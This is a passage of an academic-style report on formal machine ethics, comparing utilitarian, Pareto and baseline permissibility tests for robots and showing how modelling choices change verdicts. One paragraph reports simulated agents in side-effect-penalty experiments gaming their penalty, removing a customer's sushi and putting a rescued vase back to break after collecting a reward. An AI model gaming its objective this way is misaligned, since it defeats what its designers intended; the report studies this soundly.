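The argument from rationality supports forbidding the options that the test forbids, but it doesn't support any particular option that the test permits. If three options give two people utilities of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 0), the test rightly forbids (1, 1) because (2, 2) dominates it. The test permits both (2, 2) and (4, 0), even though (4, 0) is worse for the second person than (1, 1).

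### Whether people notice the difference

Lindner and colleagues give a psychological reason for including both tests in HERA, which is that people find a choice harder when the tests disagree about it. The evidence comes from an experiment by Kuhnert and colleagues. They group the trolley with a case in which doctors can save either a pregnant woman or her triplets, because acting and refraining have different victims. They group the boat with a hijacked aircraft that will crash into a populated area unless the military shoots it down, because the passengers, like the heaviest man, die either way. (Kuhnert and colleagues add a condition on how the passengers' deaths compare with those on the ground, but neither test needs one. The passengers' deaths contribute the same amount to both totals.)

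In the experiment, sixty people recruited online saw the trolley, pregnancy and boat dilemmas in pairs and said which decision was harder, given that the aim should be to save lives. They split evenly between the pregnancy and the trolley, but 38 found the pregnancy harder than the boat and 44 found the trolley harder than the boat. Their ratings of how much harder the chosen dilemma was, on a scale from 0 to 100, did not differ significantly.

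The result for the trolley and the boat is strong. The result for the pregnancy and the boat is weaker than Kuhnert and colleagues suggest. They report it as significant at the 0.05 level, but an exact two-sided binomial test on a split of 38 to 22 gives a p-value of about 0.052. The study also used only three stories, which differ in more than their structure. Kuhnert and colleagues call their results preliminary and ask for a replication with more people and better-matched materials. Even a perfect replication would show only how hard people find a choice, not what they are permitted to do.

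### How the two tests are related

Kuhnert and colleagues state without proof that the Pareto test permits whatever the utilitarian test permits. The proof is short. Suppose that w dominates v, and consider what changes if the robot chooses w instead of v. By the first condition, no good consequence disappears. By the third, no bad consequence appears. By the second, at least one good consequence appears or at least one bad one disappears. Every such change raises the total, so

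U(w) − U(v) = (utilities of the good consequences gained) − (utilities of the bad consequences avoided) > 0.

The second bracket contains only negative numbers, so subtracting it adds to the difference. In the boat case, throwing the man overboard gains the survival of the three and avoids their deaths, so the difference is 3 − (−3) = 6. This equals the difference between the totals, 2 − (−4).

A dominated option always has a smaller total utility than the option that dominates it, so the utilitarian test also forbids it. An option with the greatest total is therefore never dominated, which means that the Pareto test, like the utilitarian test, always permits the robot at least one option.

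If the utilities are fixed, an option can pass the Pareto test without having the greatest total utility. In the trolley case, refraining passes with a total of −4, although the alternative has a total of 4. But if every variable is either true or false, changing the sizes of the utilities while keeping their signs can give any undominated option the greatest total. The following proof is original to this report and does not come from the HERA papers.

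Let w be an undominated option, and let m be the number of consequence literals with nonzero utility. Of these, the ones that count in favour of w are the good ones that hold in w and the bad ones that do not. Give each of them a utility of size m + 1 and each of the rest a utility of size 1, keeping all the signs unchanged. Now compare w with any alternative v.

- Suppose w does better than v in at least one respect, because it has a good consequence that v lacks or avoids a bad consequence that v has. This puts w ahead by at least m + 1. Each respect in which v does better reduces the lead by 1, and there are at most m − 1 of these. So w has the greater total, by at least 2.
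- Suppose w does better than v in no respect. Then v has all of w's good consequences, and w has all of v's bad ones. If v did better in any respect, it would dominate w, which contradicts the assumption that w is undominated. So w and v have the same good consequences and the same bad ones, and their totals are equal.

In neither case does v have a greater total than w, so w passes the utilitarian test with the new utilities.

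In the trolley case, four literals have utilities, so m + 1 = 5. The one man's life counts in favour of refraining, so his survival is worth 5 and his death −5. The survival of the five is worth 1 and their deaths −1. With these utilities, refraining totals 5 − 1 = 4 and throwing the switch totals −5 + 1 = −4.

Hardly anyone would defend these numbers, which make one life worth five times as much as five lives together, and this shows how weak the Pareto test is. Together, the two proofs show that it permits exactly the options that the utilitarian test would permit for some choice of sizes with the given signs. A designer who trusts the signs in a model but doesn't know the sizes can use the Pareto test to remove the options that no choice of sizes could justify.

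### When welfare comes in degrees

This equivalence depends on the variables being true or false. Suppose instead that the robot knows how well off each option would leave Ann and Bob, and that the options are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), with Ann's welfare listed first.

Suppose a robot must choose among three options that give Ann and Bob welfare of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), with Ann's listed first. No option dominates (1, 1), because (4, 0) is worse for Bob and (0, 4) is worse for Ann. If Ann's welfare has a positive weight a and Bob's has a positive weight b, the weighted totals are 4a, 4b and a + b. If a is at least as great as b, then a + b is at most 2a, which is less than 4a. If b is greater, then a + b is less than 2b, which is less than 4b. Every utilitarian test with positive weights therefore forbids (1, 1).

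A weighted sum never selects (1, 1) because the point halfway between the other two options, (4, 0) and (0, 4), is (2, 2), which is better for both people. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) gives the general result that weighted sums miss any efficient (undominated) solution that a mixture of other efficient solutions dominates. But (2, 2) is not one of the robot's options. If the robot tossed a fair coin between (4, 0) and (0, 4), each person would have an expected welfare of 2, but one of them would still end up with 0.

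Engineers face the same problem when they design something with several objectives, such as a bridge that should be light and stiff. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) sets out two theorems about it. According to the first, any option with the best weighted sum is efficient if all the weights are positive. This is the graded version of the proof that the Pareto test permits whatever the utilitarian test permits. The weights must be positive because, if Bob's welfare had a weight of zero, (4, 0) would tie with (4, 3), which dominates it.

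The second theorem is a converse that holds only under a convexity condition. Roughly, for any mixture of two available outcomes, some available outcome must be at least as good in every respect. A short list of separate options usually fails this condition. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a language-model interface for problems with several objectives, calls outcomes like (1, 1) "unsupported" and warns that weighted sums may miss them. A robot's designer should therefore compare the options in pairs, because trying thousands of weightings and keeping every winner would lose (1, 1), even though the Pareto test permits it.

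The equivalence holds for true-or-false variables because that model lets each literal have a utility of any size. With graded welfare, a weight multiplies a person's whole scale, so Ann's first unit must count for exactly a quarter of her four units, and the equivalence fails. If the first unit could count for more than the later ones, (1, 1) could win. For example, if each person's first unit were worth 10 and each further unit were worth 1, (4, 0) and (0, 4) would each total 13, and (1, 1) would total 20.

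Prioritarians make this kind of adjustment. On the square-root scale that illustrated Sen's objection to Harsanyi, the three options tie at 2. A slightly more curved scale would rank (1, 1) first. So by permitting (1, 1), the Pareto test allows for a view that many people hold and that no set of weights on welfare can represent.

### Inaction as a baseline

People often confuse the Pareto test with a stricter rule, the baseline test. The baseline test fixes one option as the default, usually inaction. It always permits the default, and it permits any other option only if that option is what economists call a Pareto improvement on the default, which means that it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

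| Option | Utilitarian test | Pareto test | Baseline test (default: refrain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley: throw the switch | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Trolley: refrain | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Boat: throw the man overboard | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Boat: refrain | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| Mr Smith: lie | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Mr Smith: refrain | Forbids | Permits | Permits |

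The baseline test forbids throwing the switch because the man on the side track would be better off if the bystander did nothing. The Pareto test compares every option with every other and gives none a special status, so it does not favor him over the five.

The baseline test is also more lenient in one way, since it lets the crew stand by while all four people drown, which the Pareto test forbids. With more options, it can also permit a departure from doing nothing that another option dominates. If doing nothing gives two people (0, 0) and the robot could instead give them (1, 1) or (2, 2), the baseline test permits both, although (2, 2) dominates (1, 1).

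If no option dominates the default, there is no Pareto improvement on it, so the baseline test forbids every departure and the robot must do nothing. This happens in the trolley case and the Mr Smith case. Most real choices make somebody worse off, so a robot that followed the baseline test would do very little.

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends HERA's principles from single actions to sequences of actions and includes a similar rule. Its do-no-harm principle permits a plan only if every bad fact in the final state would still be there no matter which of the plan's actions the robot skipped. The principle forbids throwing the switch and always permits an empty plan. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) states it more simply, as a requirement that the plan not cause a bad outcome.

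Unlike the baseline test, do-no-harm depends only on bad facts, so a plan can pass without improving anything. It also compares the plan with every shortened version of itself, while the baseline test compares it only with doing nothing. Suppose a robot cures a patient and then makes him ill again. He ends up as ill as he would have been without the robot, but do-no-harm forbids the plan because skipping its second half would have left him healthy. An earlier version by Weld and Etzioni permits harm in the final state if it was already there at the start.

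Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel also formalise a rule based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. Their version rejects any plan that ends in a harm that another plan would have avoided. In the trolley case it forbids both options, while the baseline test forbids only throwing the switch and the Pareto test forbids neither.

### Who sets the baseline

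The baseline test protects people from losing what they would have had under the default, so whoever chooses the default largely determines which options pass. In the earlier example of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1), no option dominates another, so only the default passes. If the default gives Ann everything, the test forbids any change that would give Bob something.

Political theorists have argued about this for decades in connection with the economist James Buchanan, who held that changes to a society's basic rules should have everyone's agreement. *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of his book with Gordon Tullock, measures gains from a zero point with no collective action. Reformers, however, have to start from the world as it is, and a change that everyone accepts is presumably a Pareto improvement on it. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) points out that the status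 quo may already favour one group, and that a reform may be intended to end that advantage. On Buchanan's approach, the reformers would have to compensate the favoured group for its losses.

*Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, a defence of Buchanan, replies that his critics have an equally hard task, because if they reject the status quo as a starting point, they need some other standard for judging whether it is legitimate. This is a good reply to a critic who wants a different baseline, but it does not apply to the Pareto test, which has no baseline. The test permits (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1) regardless of what each person has at the start. It therefore protects nobody, and Ann could lose everything to Bob without the robot breaking any rule.

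Custom can also set the default. Under the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), an action harms someone only if it leaves them below a default level of utility and causes them to be worse off than some alternative would have. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the natural default is that the waiter gets one, so a diner who decides not to tip harms him. The same decision harms no one in European countries where nobody expects a tip, even though the causal structure and the utilities are identical. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default and regard the room for disagreement as a merit of their definition. It is a merit in a definition of harm, because it shows what people are disagreeing about, but somebody must settle the disagreement before a robot has to act.

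*Counterfactual harm* (2022) uses a default action instead of a default level of utility. Anyone asking whether an action does harm must specify the default, much as a medical trial must specify the treatment it compares a new drug with. Beckers and colleagues object that an agent who performs the default action could then never do harm. If the default for a doctor is to follow clinical guidelines, and a patient has a terrible allergic reaction to the recommended drug, the doctor has harmed the patient but the definition does not count it. The objection seems even more serious for a robot that knows the consequences. The doctor could not have foreseen the reaction, but the baseline test would let the robot prescribe the drug knowing that the patient would react to it.

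Even "doing nothing" is ambiguous. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied simulated agents that receive a penalty for changing their surroundings relative to a baseline. One baseline was the world's starting state. In a simulated restaurant, a customer ate a dish of sushi when it reached the end of a conveyor belt. The starting state could not be restored after he ate it, so the agent had an incentive to take the dish off the belt first.

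Krakovna and colleagues avoided this problem by using what would have happened if the agent had never acted as the baseline, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this created a new problem in a simulation where the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off the belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken at the end of the belt, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. A robot using the baseline test would have no such incentive, because an intact vase would count as an improvement in its model.

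Krakovna and colleagues' preferred baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its latest step. One difficulty with this baseline does carry over to the baseline test. Suppose a robot has just put a vase on the belt. If it now does nothing, the vase will break, so a broken vase has become the default and the robot may leave the vase there. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by projecting the effects of each action forward, so that the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it puts the vase on the belt.

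A case from Beckers and colleagues involves several of these choices. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and is on course to hit it within 8 seconds. The driver, Bob, is assumed to need 10 seconds to take over, so the designers have given the car only two options. If it does nothing, Bob is severely injured, with a utility of 0. If it steers into the safety fence, his injuries are less severe, with a utility of 0.5. With inaction as the default, steering into the fence is a Pareto improvement and the baseline test permits it. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, with a utility of 1, the car harms him by steering into the fence, though the manufacturer can reply that doing nothing would have been worse.

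Bob objects that the car had a third option, which was to alert him. He says he would then have swerved around the obstacle unharmed. If he is right, and only his welfare counts, alerting him dominates steering into the fence, so the Pareto test forbids what the car did. But if the manufacturer's two options are the only ones listed, the test requires the car to steer into the fence. The test needs no default, but its result depends on the list of options, which the manufacturer wrote in this case.

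## How the choice of variables changes the verdict

Even when the list of options is complete, someone has to choose the variables that describe each option's consequences. Two modellers who describe the same facts truthfully and agree on how bad each death or injury is can still reach different verdicts if they choose different variables.

Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, show this with a lever that diverts a trolley from one person to another. They apply a principle that permits any action that is not bad in itself. Pulling the lever is permitted because they give it a utility of 0. Many textbooks say that this kind of ethics forbids pulling, and the model would forbid it too if the action had a negative utility. A negative utility would suit a modeller who thinks that pulling the lever and causing the death are the same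 act. Outside critics Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly, in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, that formalising a moral problem is as hard as formalising the principle that is supposed to solve it.

### One death or four

In the original boat model, the heaviest man's death has its own variable, which is true whatever the crew do. Suppose a modeller instead uses c1 for "exactly one person dies" and c2 for "all four die":

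c1 := a1
c2 := ¬a1.

Both equations are correct. Suppose c1 has a utility of −1 and its negation +1, and c2 has −4 and its negation +4. Throwing the man overboard totals −1 + 4 = 3, and refraining totals 1 − 4 = −3. The utilitarian test still requires the crew to throw him, by the same margin of 6 as before. But refraining now has a good consequence that throwing lacks, the negation of c1 (it is not the case that exactly one person dies). Throwing therefore no longer dominates refraining, so the Pareto test permits the crew to let everyone drown.

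Setting both positive utilities to 0 removes the +1 that rewards the crew for avoiding a single death by causing four, but there is still no dominance, because "exactly one person dies" remains a bad consequence of throwing that refraining lacks. The equations are now the same as in the trolley case, and the model does not include the fact that the heaviest man is among the four.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In the trolley case, let c1 be "at least one person dies", with a utility of −1, and c2 "at least five people die", with −4, and give their negations 0. Throwing the switch totals −1 and refraining totals −5, as if each death counted for −1. But c1 is true under both options and c2 is true only if the bystander refrains, so throwing the switch dominates refraining, and the Pareto test forbids refraining. These variables count deaths without identifying who dies, so the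 man on the side track becomes interchangeable with one of the five. This is harmless for the utilitarian test if every life has the same utility, but for the Pareto test it removes the conflict between people that made the case difficult.

Sarmiento and colleagues give a more realistic case in which it matters who is affected. An agent must decide whether to make a vaccine compulsory. The decision becomes harder if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and harder again if most of them belong to one sex or ethnic group. A single variable for "some people have an allergic reaction" would be true in each of these situations, so it could not distinguish them.

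### A bruise and a fracture

The same problem can arise with only one person. Suppose a care robot sees Mr Smith falling. If it grabs his arm (a1), he gets a bruise, and if it does nothing (a2), he gets a fracture. A modeller might write

bruise := a1
fracture := ¬a1

with utilities of −1 and −10, and 0 for the negations. The utilitarian test requires the robot to grab him. The Pareto test permits it to let him fall, because the bruise is a bad consequence that letting him fall avoids.

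The modeller can correct this by using thresholds. Let c1 be "he has an injury at least as bad as a bruise" and c2 be "he has an injury at least as bad as a fracture". Then c1 is true under both options, but c2 is true only if the robot lets him fall, so grabbing his arm dominates letting him fall.

The recoding works because the Pareto test uses only the signs of the utilities. With separate variables, we can infer from the signs that a bruise and a fracture are both bad, but not which is worse. As the previous section showed, an undominated option can always win for some choice of sizes, which here would have to make a bruise worse than a fracture. The threshold variables rule this out because a fracture then counts as all the harm of a bruise plus a further harm.

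This has two drawbacks. A scale with many levels needs many variables, so pain measured from 0 to 10 would need ten. Each variable's utility also has to be the increment over the level below. To keep the fracture at −10 in total, "at least a fracture" must have a utility of −9, since "at least a bruise" already contributes −1. A modeller who left it at −10 would count the first unit of harm twice and give the fracture a total of −11.

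Thresholds also require an agreed order of severity for the injuries. It is easy to rank a bruise and a fracture, but much harder to rank losing some hearing and losing some memory. If the modeller does not know which is worse, separate variables represent that ignorance better than a made-up scale.

### Dominance over consequences and dominance over people

Thresholds cannot help when one option both harms and benefits the same person. Suppose a robot can vaccinate Ann, which causes her pain (−1) and protects her from a disease (+10), and the absence of either has a utility of 0. Vaccinating her has a total utility of 9, and refraining has a total of 0. The Pareto test still permits both, because vaccinating causes pain that refraining avoids, and refraining leaves her without the protection.

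The verdict would be the same if Ann suffered the pain and Bob got the protection, even though only that case involves a conflict between people. HERA's original models do not include people, as its developers concede, so both cases have the same model with different labels on the variables.

An alternative is to apply dominance to people, as economists usually do. Add up each person's utilities under each option, then say that one option dominates another if nobody's sum is lower and somebody's is higher. Applied to the examples so far, the two kinds of dominance give these results:

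| Acting compared with refraining | Dominates over consequences? | Dominates over people? |
|---|---|---|
| Boat, original model | Yes | Yes |
| Trolley | No | No |
| Ann's pain, Ann's protection | No | Yes |
| Ann's pain, Bob's protection | No | No |
| Lying to Mr Smith | No | Yes |

If every literal with a utility belongs to exactly one person, dominance over consequences implies dominance over people, because a change that removes no good consequence and adds no bad one cannot lower anyone's sum. Dominance over people implies a greater total, because the total is the sum of everyone's sums. The converse of the first implication fails in the vaccination case, and the converse of the second fails in the trolley case. A Pareto test over people is therefore stricter than HERA's but never forbids an option with the greatest total. It requires the modeller to weigh Ann's pain against her own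 protection, but not against Bob's.

The last row of the table applies the Pareto test to people. The false belief and the better health both belong to Mr Smith, so he ends up with 4 if the robot lies and −5 if it doesn't, and the test requires the robot to lie. The baseline test, which forbade the lie when each consequence was a separate respect, would now permit it. This may be unwelcome, because it follows from adding up what is good for him without asking what he would agree to. A designer who wants Mr Smith to make his own trade-offs has some reason to apply the dominance test to consequences instead of people. That reason is much weaker for a baby who needs a vaccination and cannot weigh the pain herself.

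HERA's developers later added people to the models, but this doesn't settle the vaccination case. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, each action or consequence can affect a named person positively or negatively, but the model doesn't record by how much. The trolley model has six survival variables, one for each person, which prevents the miscounting described above. In another example, amputation harms Bob but saves his life. The Kantian principle permits it because the goal, his survival, benefits him. It would also permit amputating a leg to cure a headache, because the relief is also a benefit and the model can't compare it with the loss of the leg.

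*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, describes a version that includes both people and numerical utilities. It assigns the utilities to variables, not to people, and records only whether a variable affects a person positively or negatively. In the paper's smart-home example, being safe has a utility of 50 and affects "residents" positively. The residents are a single entry in the list of people, so the model cannot represent an evacuation that saves one of them and injures another. To test dominance over people, the modeller would need a separate utility for each combination of consequence and person.

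### Double counting and the position of zero

The trolley model gives the five people's deaths a utility of −5 and their survival +5. In a sense, this counts the same thing twice. If survival has a utility of 0 instead, throwing the switch totals −1 and refraining −5, compared with the original 4 and −4. The gap falls from 8 to 4, but throwing the switch still has the higher total. The Pareto test still permits both options, since each has a bad consequence that the other lacks. Kuhnert and colleagues mention both ways of assigning the utilities and say that their findings do not depend on the choice.

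Their claim is right for these two tests in this case because every difference shrinks by the same factor. It would fail if the modeller counted only some consequences twice. In the model of Mr Smith's robot, health has a utility of +5 and ill health −5, but a false belief has a utility while its absence has none. If the modeller gives the false belief −7, lying totals −2 and refraining totals −5, so the robot must lie. If ill health had a utility of 0, refraining would total 0 and the robot would have to tell the truth. The values +5 and −5 count health twice if the difference between health and illness was meant to be 5, but not if it was meant to be 10. The modeller has to decide on that difference before choosing either number.

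Tests that require a positive total, as the principle of double effect does, are more fragile. Throwing the switch meets this condition because one death and five survivals total −1 + 5 = 4. If survival has a utility of 0, the total is −1 and the principle forbids the action, which then also fails another condition because no positive consequence is intended. The verdict changes even though the situation is the same and five deaths are still judged to be worse than one by the same amount.

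A smart home described by Dennis and colleagues shows the same effect. Every ten minutes, it checks whether a light is on and switches it off if the resulting state would have a utility above zero. Having the light off is worth +1 because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 in the evening and 0 at night, when people are asleep, so at night the total is 1 and the light goes off. If the modeller had recorded the saving as −1 for having the light on and 0 for having it off, the total would be 0 and the light would stay on until morning. A utilitarian test would compare the two states and switch the light off under either coding.

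A modeller can also count a harm twice by attaching it both to an action and to its result. In their work on action plans, Lindner and colleagues model the footbridge case, where a bystander can stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it. The push has a utility of −1 and his death another −1. Their utilitarian test adds up the utilities of only the facts in the final state, so it ignores the push. But they note that a modeller who cares about intermediate events can carry them forward into the final state. Suppose only one person is on the track. Both options total 0 when the push is left out, so the test permits either. Including the push lowers the total for pushing to −1, so the test forbids it. This counts the harm twice if the push is bad only because it kills, but not if pushing people is bad in itself. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to decide whether the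 values of actions and facts should be consistent.

Sarmiento and colleagues describe a case that raises the same question for the Pareto test. Waste from a loudspeaker factory has already polluted a river so badly that a village downstream has lost its drinking water. A second factory, which makes life-saving medicines, must decide whether to start production, which would raise the pollution to twice the level at which the water becomes untreatable. If the variables are "the village has no water" and "the patients get their medicine", starting production dominates waiting. If the modeller adds "pollution reaches twice the limit" as a bad consequence, starting production no longer dominates. The extra variable is justified if the additional pollution does further harm, such as keeping the water undrinkable for longer. Otherwise, it counts the village's loss twice.

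### Effects that combine

Because the models add utilities, they can leave out harms that arise only from a combination. Suppose a robot can give a patient drug A, drug B or both. Each drug relieves a different symptom, which has utility +2, but together they damage the liver. If the only consequence variables are the two kinds of relief, giving both drugs has a total utility of 4 and dominates giving either alone. Both tests then require the robot to give both drugs, despite the liver damage.

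The modeller can repair this with a third consequence,

liver damage := drug A ∧ drug B,

and give it a utility of −10. Giving both drugs now totals 2 + 2 − 10 = −6, and the utilitarian test forbids it. The Pareto test still permits it, because the combination relieves both symptoms, which neither drug does alone. If dominance applied to people, the patient would have −6 with both drugs and 2 with either one, so the test would forbid the combination.

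In principle, the modeller can always add such variables, since any combination of true-or-false consequences can have its own variable. But there are many combinations, and the modeller has to know which ones matter. With 10 consequences there are 45 pairs, and with 20 there are 190.

### What counts as a bad consequence

The position of zero also affects whether one action dominates another. Kuhnert and colleagues' printed definition, unlike that of Lindner and colleagues, counts neutral consequences as bad, so throwing the man overboard does not dominate refraining. Refraining does not dominate throwing him overboard either, because "the ship sinks" is also neutral and would count as a bad consequence of refraining. The Pareto test would therefore permit both options.

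The problem would extend well beyond the boat example. Whenever two options differ over a neutral fact, each would have a "bad" consequence that the other lacks, so neither could dominate. Causal models contain many neutral facts because their equations trace how actions lead to the outcomes that matter. A modeller could restore the boat result by deleting the ship and writing that the three others die if the crew refrain, but the verdict would then depend on whether the model included the ship.

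Even that repair works only if survival has a positive utility. If survival has a utility of 0, as Kuhnert and colleagues say it could, then "the three do not die" would also be bad, and throwing the man overboard would still not dominate. Their claim that the choice makes no difference therefore holds only if "bad" means below zero.

Later definitions support that reading. In their work on action plans, Lindner and colleagues call a fact bad if its utility is below zero and indifferent if its utility is zero. Lindner and Möllney also have a separate category for neutral consequences, but their printed condition for "bad" is a utility greater than zero, the same as for "good". Survival would then be both good and bad, and death would be neither. Since they call the deaths in their example bad, this must be another misprint.

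### Inspecting and correcting the model

Defenders of explicit models can reply that all these mistakes are visible. Anyone who reads the equations for the boat can see that they leave out the heaviest man's death.

A model can look right to every reader and still give a terrible verdict. Dennis and Fisher found this with a smart home that must evacuate people from a fire in the dark. They gave "lights on" a utility of −1 for the electricity and "people are safe" +10. Turning on the lights and evacuating totals 9, so the utilitarian test requires it. But the house was using the principle of double effect, which forbade the evacuation because the lights were slightly bad and were a means of getting people out.

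The developers could not agree on a solution, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards making electricity use a separate consequence of the lights being on. Electricity use would then be a side effect of the rescue rather than a means to it. This does not affect the utilitarian test, which ignores causal order. Nor does it help the Pareto test, which permits the house to do nothing under either version because doing nothing saves electricity. Dennis and Fisher conclude that having the people affected read and approve a model is not enough.

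They also recommend checking the model against specific scenarios. For the smart home, they tried to verify that it would always evacuate if there was a fire, whatever the time of day or other circumstances. Such checks are a better defence of explicit models than their readability, because a program can check every combination of background facts, which is more than a reader can do. Someone still has to think of the right scenario, though. Dennis and colleagues use similar checks when utilities change with the context. They also report that users found it difficult to specify the goals of each action, so their system works them out from the causal equations and a simpler list of overall goals.

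Explanations can also help expose a bad model. Lindner and Möllney's program extracts reasons from the same logical formulas that produce a judgement. It can output, for example, that refraining from pulling the lever is permissible because it does not cause person 1's death or person 2's survival. If a similar program explained the Pareto verdict on the miscoded boat, its explanation would have to include that refraining avoids exactly one death, and most people would notice that something was wrong.

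Language models offer a different kind of explanation, which may not reflect what is distinctive about each case. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that each model's profile of moral reasoning was nearly identical across six different dilemmas and three types of prompt. This is a reason for caution about letting a language model judge a case directly and explain itself afterwards. It is a weaker objection to having one draft a causal model, because people and programs could check the draft's variables before the robot used them. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) proposes a related combination of learning, causal understanding and intermediate representations, but its framework and proposed theorems do not establish how reliably a learning system would choose the right variables.

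A HERA robot can learn by updating its beliefs about utilities when people praise or condemn something, but this would not correct the verdict in the boat case. The robot could learn that four deaths are far worse than one. But as long as "exactly one person dies" was bad and had its own variable, no change in the sizes of the utilities would make throwing the man overboard dominate refraining.

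## Whether one person's utility can be measured against another's

Suppose option X gives Ann a utility of 10 and Ben 0, while option Y gives Ann 0 and Ben 6. X has the greater total, so the utilitarian test requires it. If every number on Ben's scale is doubled, X still gives him 0 but Y gives him 12, so the test requires Y. The Pareto test permits both options on either scale, because Ann does better under X and Ben does better under Y.

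Doubling Ben's numbers leaves his preferences unchanged, including his preferences between gambles, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves a room equally warm. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility gets. In this example, X has the greater total as long as one unit of Ben's utility counts for less than 10/6 (about 1.67) units of Ann's. Setting the ratio between their units requires an interpersonal comparison, which is a claim that one person's gain or level of welfare is greater than, equal to or less than another's. A robot can know all the consequences of its options without knowing this ratio.

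### Robbins's doubt

Utilitarian economists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries compared people's gains and losses without much hesitation. In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins persuaded much of the profession that such comparisons have no scientific basis. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, the text of his Nobel lecture, quotes a line from Robbins that sums up the doubt: "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". (Robbins had taken it from the Victorian economist W. S. Jevons.)

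In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a short comment first published in 1938, Robbins (1997) explains how he came to hold this view. He had read about an official in India who explained Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the claim but could not see how to refute it by observation. The Brahmin was in effect multiplying his own utility scale by ten, and both men would have behaved the same whether or not he was right.

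Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice* separates two difficulties in comparing people's utility. The numbers on each person's scale depend on an arbitrary choice of unit, and some people may feel things more strongly than others. Agreeing on a name for the unit would not show whether Ben feels things more strongly than Ann.

Robbins's conclusion was milder than his reputation suggests. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, notes that Robbins considered these comparisons purely normative but still gave normative analysis an important role in economics. Robbins called the practical implications of his disagreement with a colleague, Roy Harrod, "very slender". His argument therefore allows a robot's designer to compare Ann with Ben, but it implies that the comparison is a moral judgement, much like the designer's decision that a false belief is worth −1,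 and that no measurement of the two people can replace it.

Many economists nevertheless stopped making such comparisons. Almost sixty years later, Ng complained in *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* (1997) that the profession was still strongly biased against them, and defended them.

### Everyday comparisons, similar bodies and exchanged positions

The most direct reply to Robbins is that people compare each other's welfare all the time, and some of their comparisons are hard to dispute. Pivato imagines that Zara and her family and friends are healthy, safe and comfortable, while Juan and his are suffering in a concentration camp or dying of haemorrhagic fever. Zara is better off on any account of welfare. If their circumstances were roughly equal, it would be difficult to say who was happier. So crude comparisons seem possible even if precise ones are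 not.

Pivato adds that people make similar comparisons within their own lives. Someone who saves for old age judges that her older self will get more out of the money, although that self may have different tastes. A depressed patient considering treatment has to compare life with and without it, as two rather different people. A sceptic can answer that memory connects the stages of one life but does not connect Ann to Ben. This is a fair answer, though the connection between a woman at 20 and the same woman at 80 may be rather weak.

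Sen cites an argument by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that people could understand much about other minds without comparing them with their own. Ann recognises that Ben is in pain by drawing on her own experience of pain. It would then be odd for her to be sure that he is in pain but hold that his pain can't be compared with anything she has felt.

Ann and Ben's bodies provide further evidence. They have similar nervous systems, flinch at similar injuries and get relief from the same drugs, and the simplest explanation is that a broken arm hurts one of them about as much as the other. Harsanyi reasoned this way in his 1955 article. Mongin (1994) points out that the article contains a direct argument that interpersonal comparisons have a factual basis, as well as the famous theorem. Harsanyi thought it unscientific to suppose a hidden difference between two people who are alike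 in every relevant way that anyone can observe.

That is a good answer to the Brahmin, who had no evidence of his tenfold capacity. It is less helpful where people visibly differ, as when someone is born unable to feel pain. We can also infer little from similar nerves about how Ann's love of opera compares with Ben's love of football.

For such cases, Harsanyi relied on the impartial observer of his second argument, who imagines being each person in turn. The observer should ask whether she would rather be Ann at the opera or Ben at the match, not which event she would rather attend herself. Harsanyi believed that observers who knew enough about what shapes people's tastes would all give the same answer. This is doubtful, because two observers could know exactly how Ann came to love opera and still disagree about whether they would like to be her. The exercise does guard against the common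 mistake of judging other people's gains by one's own tastes.

So far, utility has meant how people feel. Sen argues that comparisons can be about something else, and that feelings are sometimes a bad guide. People who have lived for years in poverty or under oppression may learn to enjoy small things and to want only what they can get. A care robot that scaled utilities by how strongly residents complained would give the least to those who had learned not to complain. It could instead compare residents' injuries, resources or what they are able to do, which Sen calls their capabilities.

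A robot can observe such things more easily than feelings, but the problem of comparing people remains. If Ann has better hearing and Ben has better mobility, somebody has to combine hearing and mobility into one index. Pivato, following Kenneth Arrow, says that whoever does this must also justify using the same index for two people who want different things from life.

The choice between X and Y depends on whether a unit of Ben's utility is worth 1.5 or 2 units of Ann's, and none of these replies settles that. But they make it hard to believe that a ratio of a million is as reasonable as a ratio of one.

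### What each test needs to know

A utility scale is ordinal if only the order of its numbers means anything, and cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps between them mean something too. Whether two people's scales can be compared is a separate question, and their gains may be comparable even when their levels are not. Suppose two climbers carry altimeters marked in metres, each set to zero at a different unknown height. The readings show who has climbed further but not who is higher. Levels can also be comparable when gains are not, as when the climbers have no altimeters but can see which of them is higher.

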